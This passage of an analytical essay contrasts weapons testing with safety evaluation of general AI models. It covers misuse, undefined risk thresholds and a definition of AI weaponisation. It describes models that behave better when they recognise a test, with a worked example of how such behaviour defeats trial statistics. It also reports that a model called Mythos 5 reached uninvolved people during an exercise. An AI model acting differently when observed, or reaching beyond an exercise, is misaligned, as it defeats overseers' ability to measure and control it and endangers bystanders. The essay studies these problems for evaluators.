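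### Where the analogy breaks down

A weapons reviewer can usually set misuse aside, but anyone assessing a general model has to consider it, because the same model may help both a student and a thief. Blycha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. A statement of expected use would therefore make test results easier to interpret, but the assessment could not be limited to that use.

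General models also have few settled legal rules to meet. A lawyer can check a bullet against a treaty that bans bullets of a certain kind, but no treaty defines how much catastrophic risk is "low". Two companies could both report "low" risk when one means a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year and the other means 1 in 100. Over ten years, those chances add up to about 1 per cent and nearly 10 per cent.

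Gupta and Reddie try to fill part of this gap with a definition of AI weaponisation based on humanitarian law. It covers deliberate use and a system's immediate capability to cause harm or "create an asymmetric advantage in conflict". Including capability helps regulators because they would not have to prove what a developer intended. But the definition might cover almost any capable model, since good translation or logistics software can give an army an advantage. Regulators would still need to decide which capabilities are serious enough to restrict.

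The most important difference is that a general model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. A tank recogniser can fail outside the test range because the pictures are different, but it cannot detect that it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but the two organisations disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

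A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test undermines the statistics that weapons reviewers rely on. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 5 per cent of real tasks, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 99 tests out of 100. It would misbehave in only about 1 test in 2,000 and have about an 86 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without an error. For a gun or a recogniser tested in its expected conditions, 300 error-free trials would support the claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent. This model's error rate in use would be five times that limit, and more tests of the same kind would do little to reveal it.

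Making a test harder to tell from real work can also make it more dangerous. Real internet access made AISI's exercise more like ordinary use, but it also meant that Mythos 5 could reach people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic reports that AISI no longer leaves that access on by default, which protects bystanders but may make the test easier to recognise. Evaluators therefore also need records of what models do in ordinary work, which only the company they are assessing can provide.
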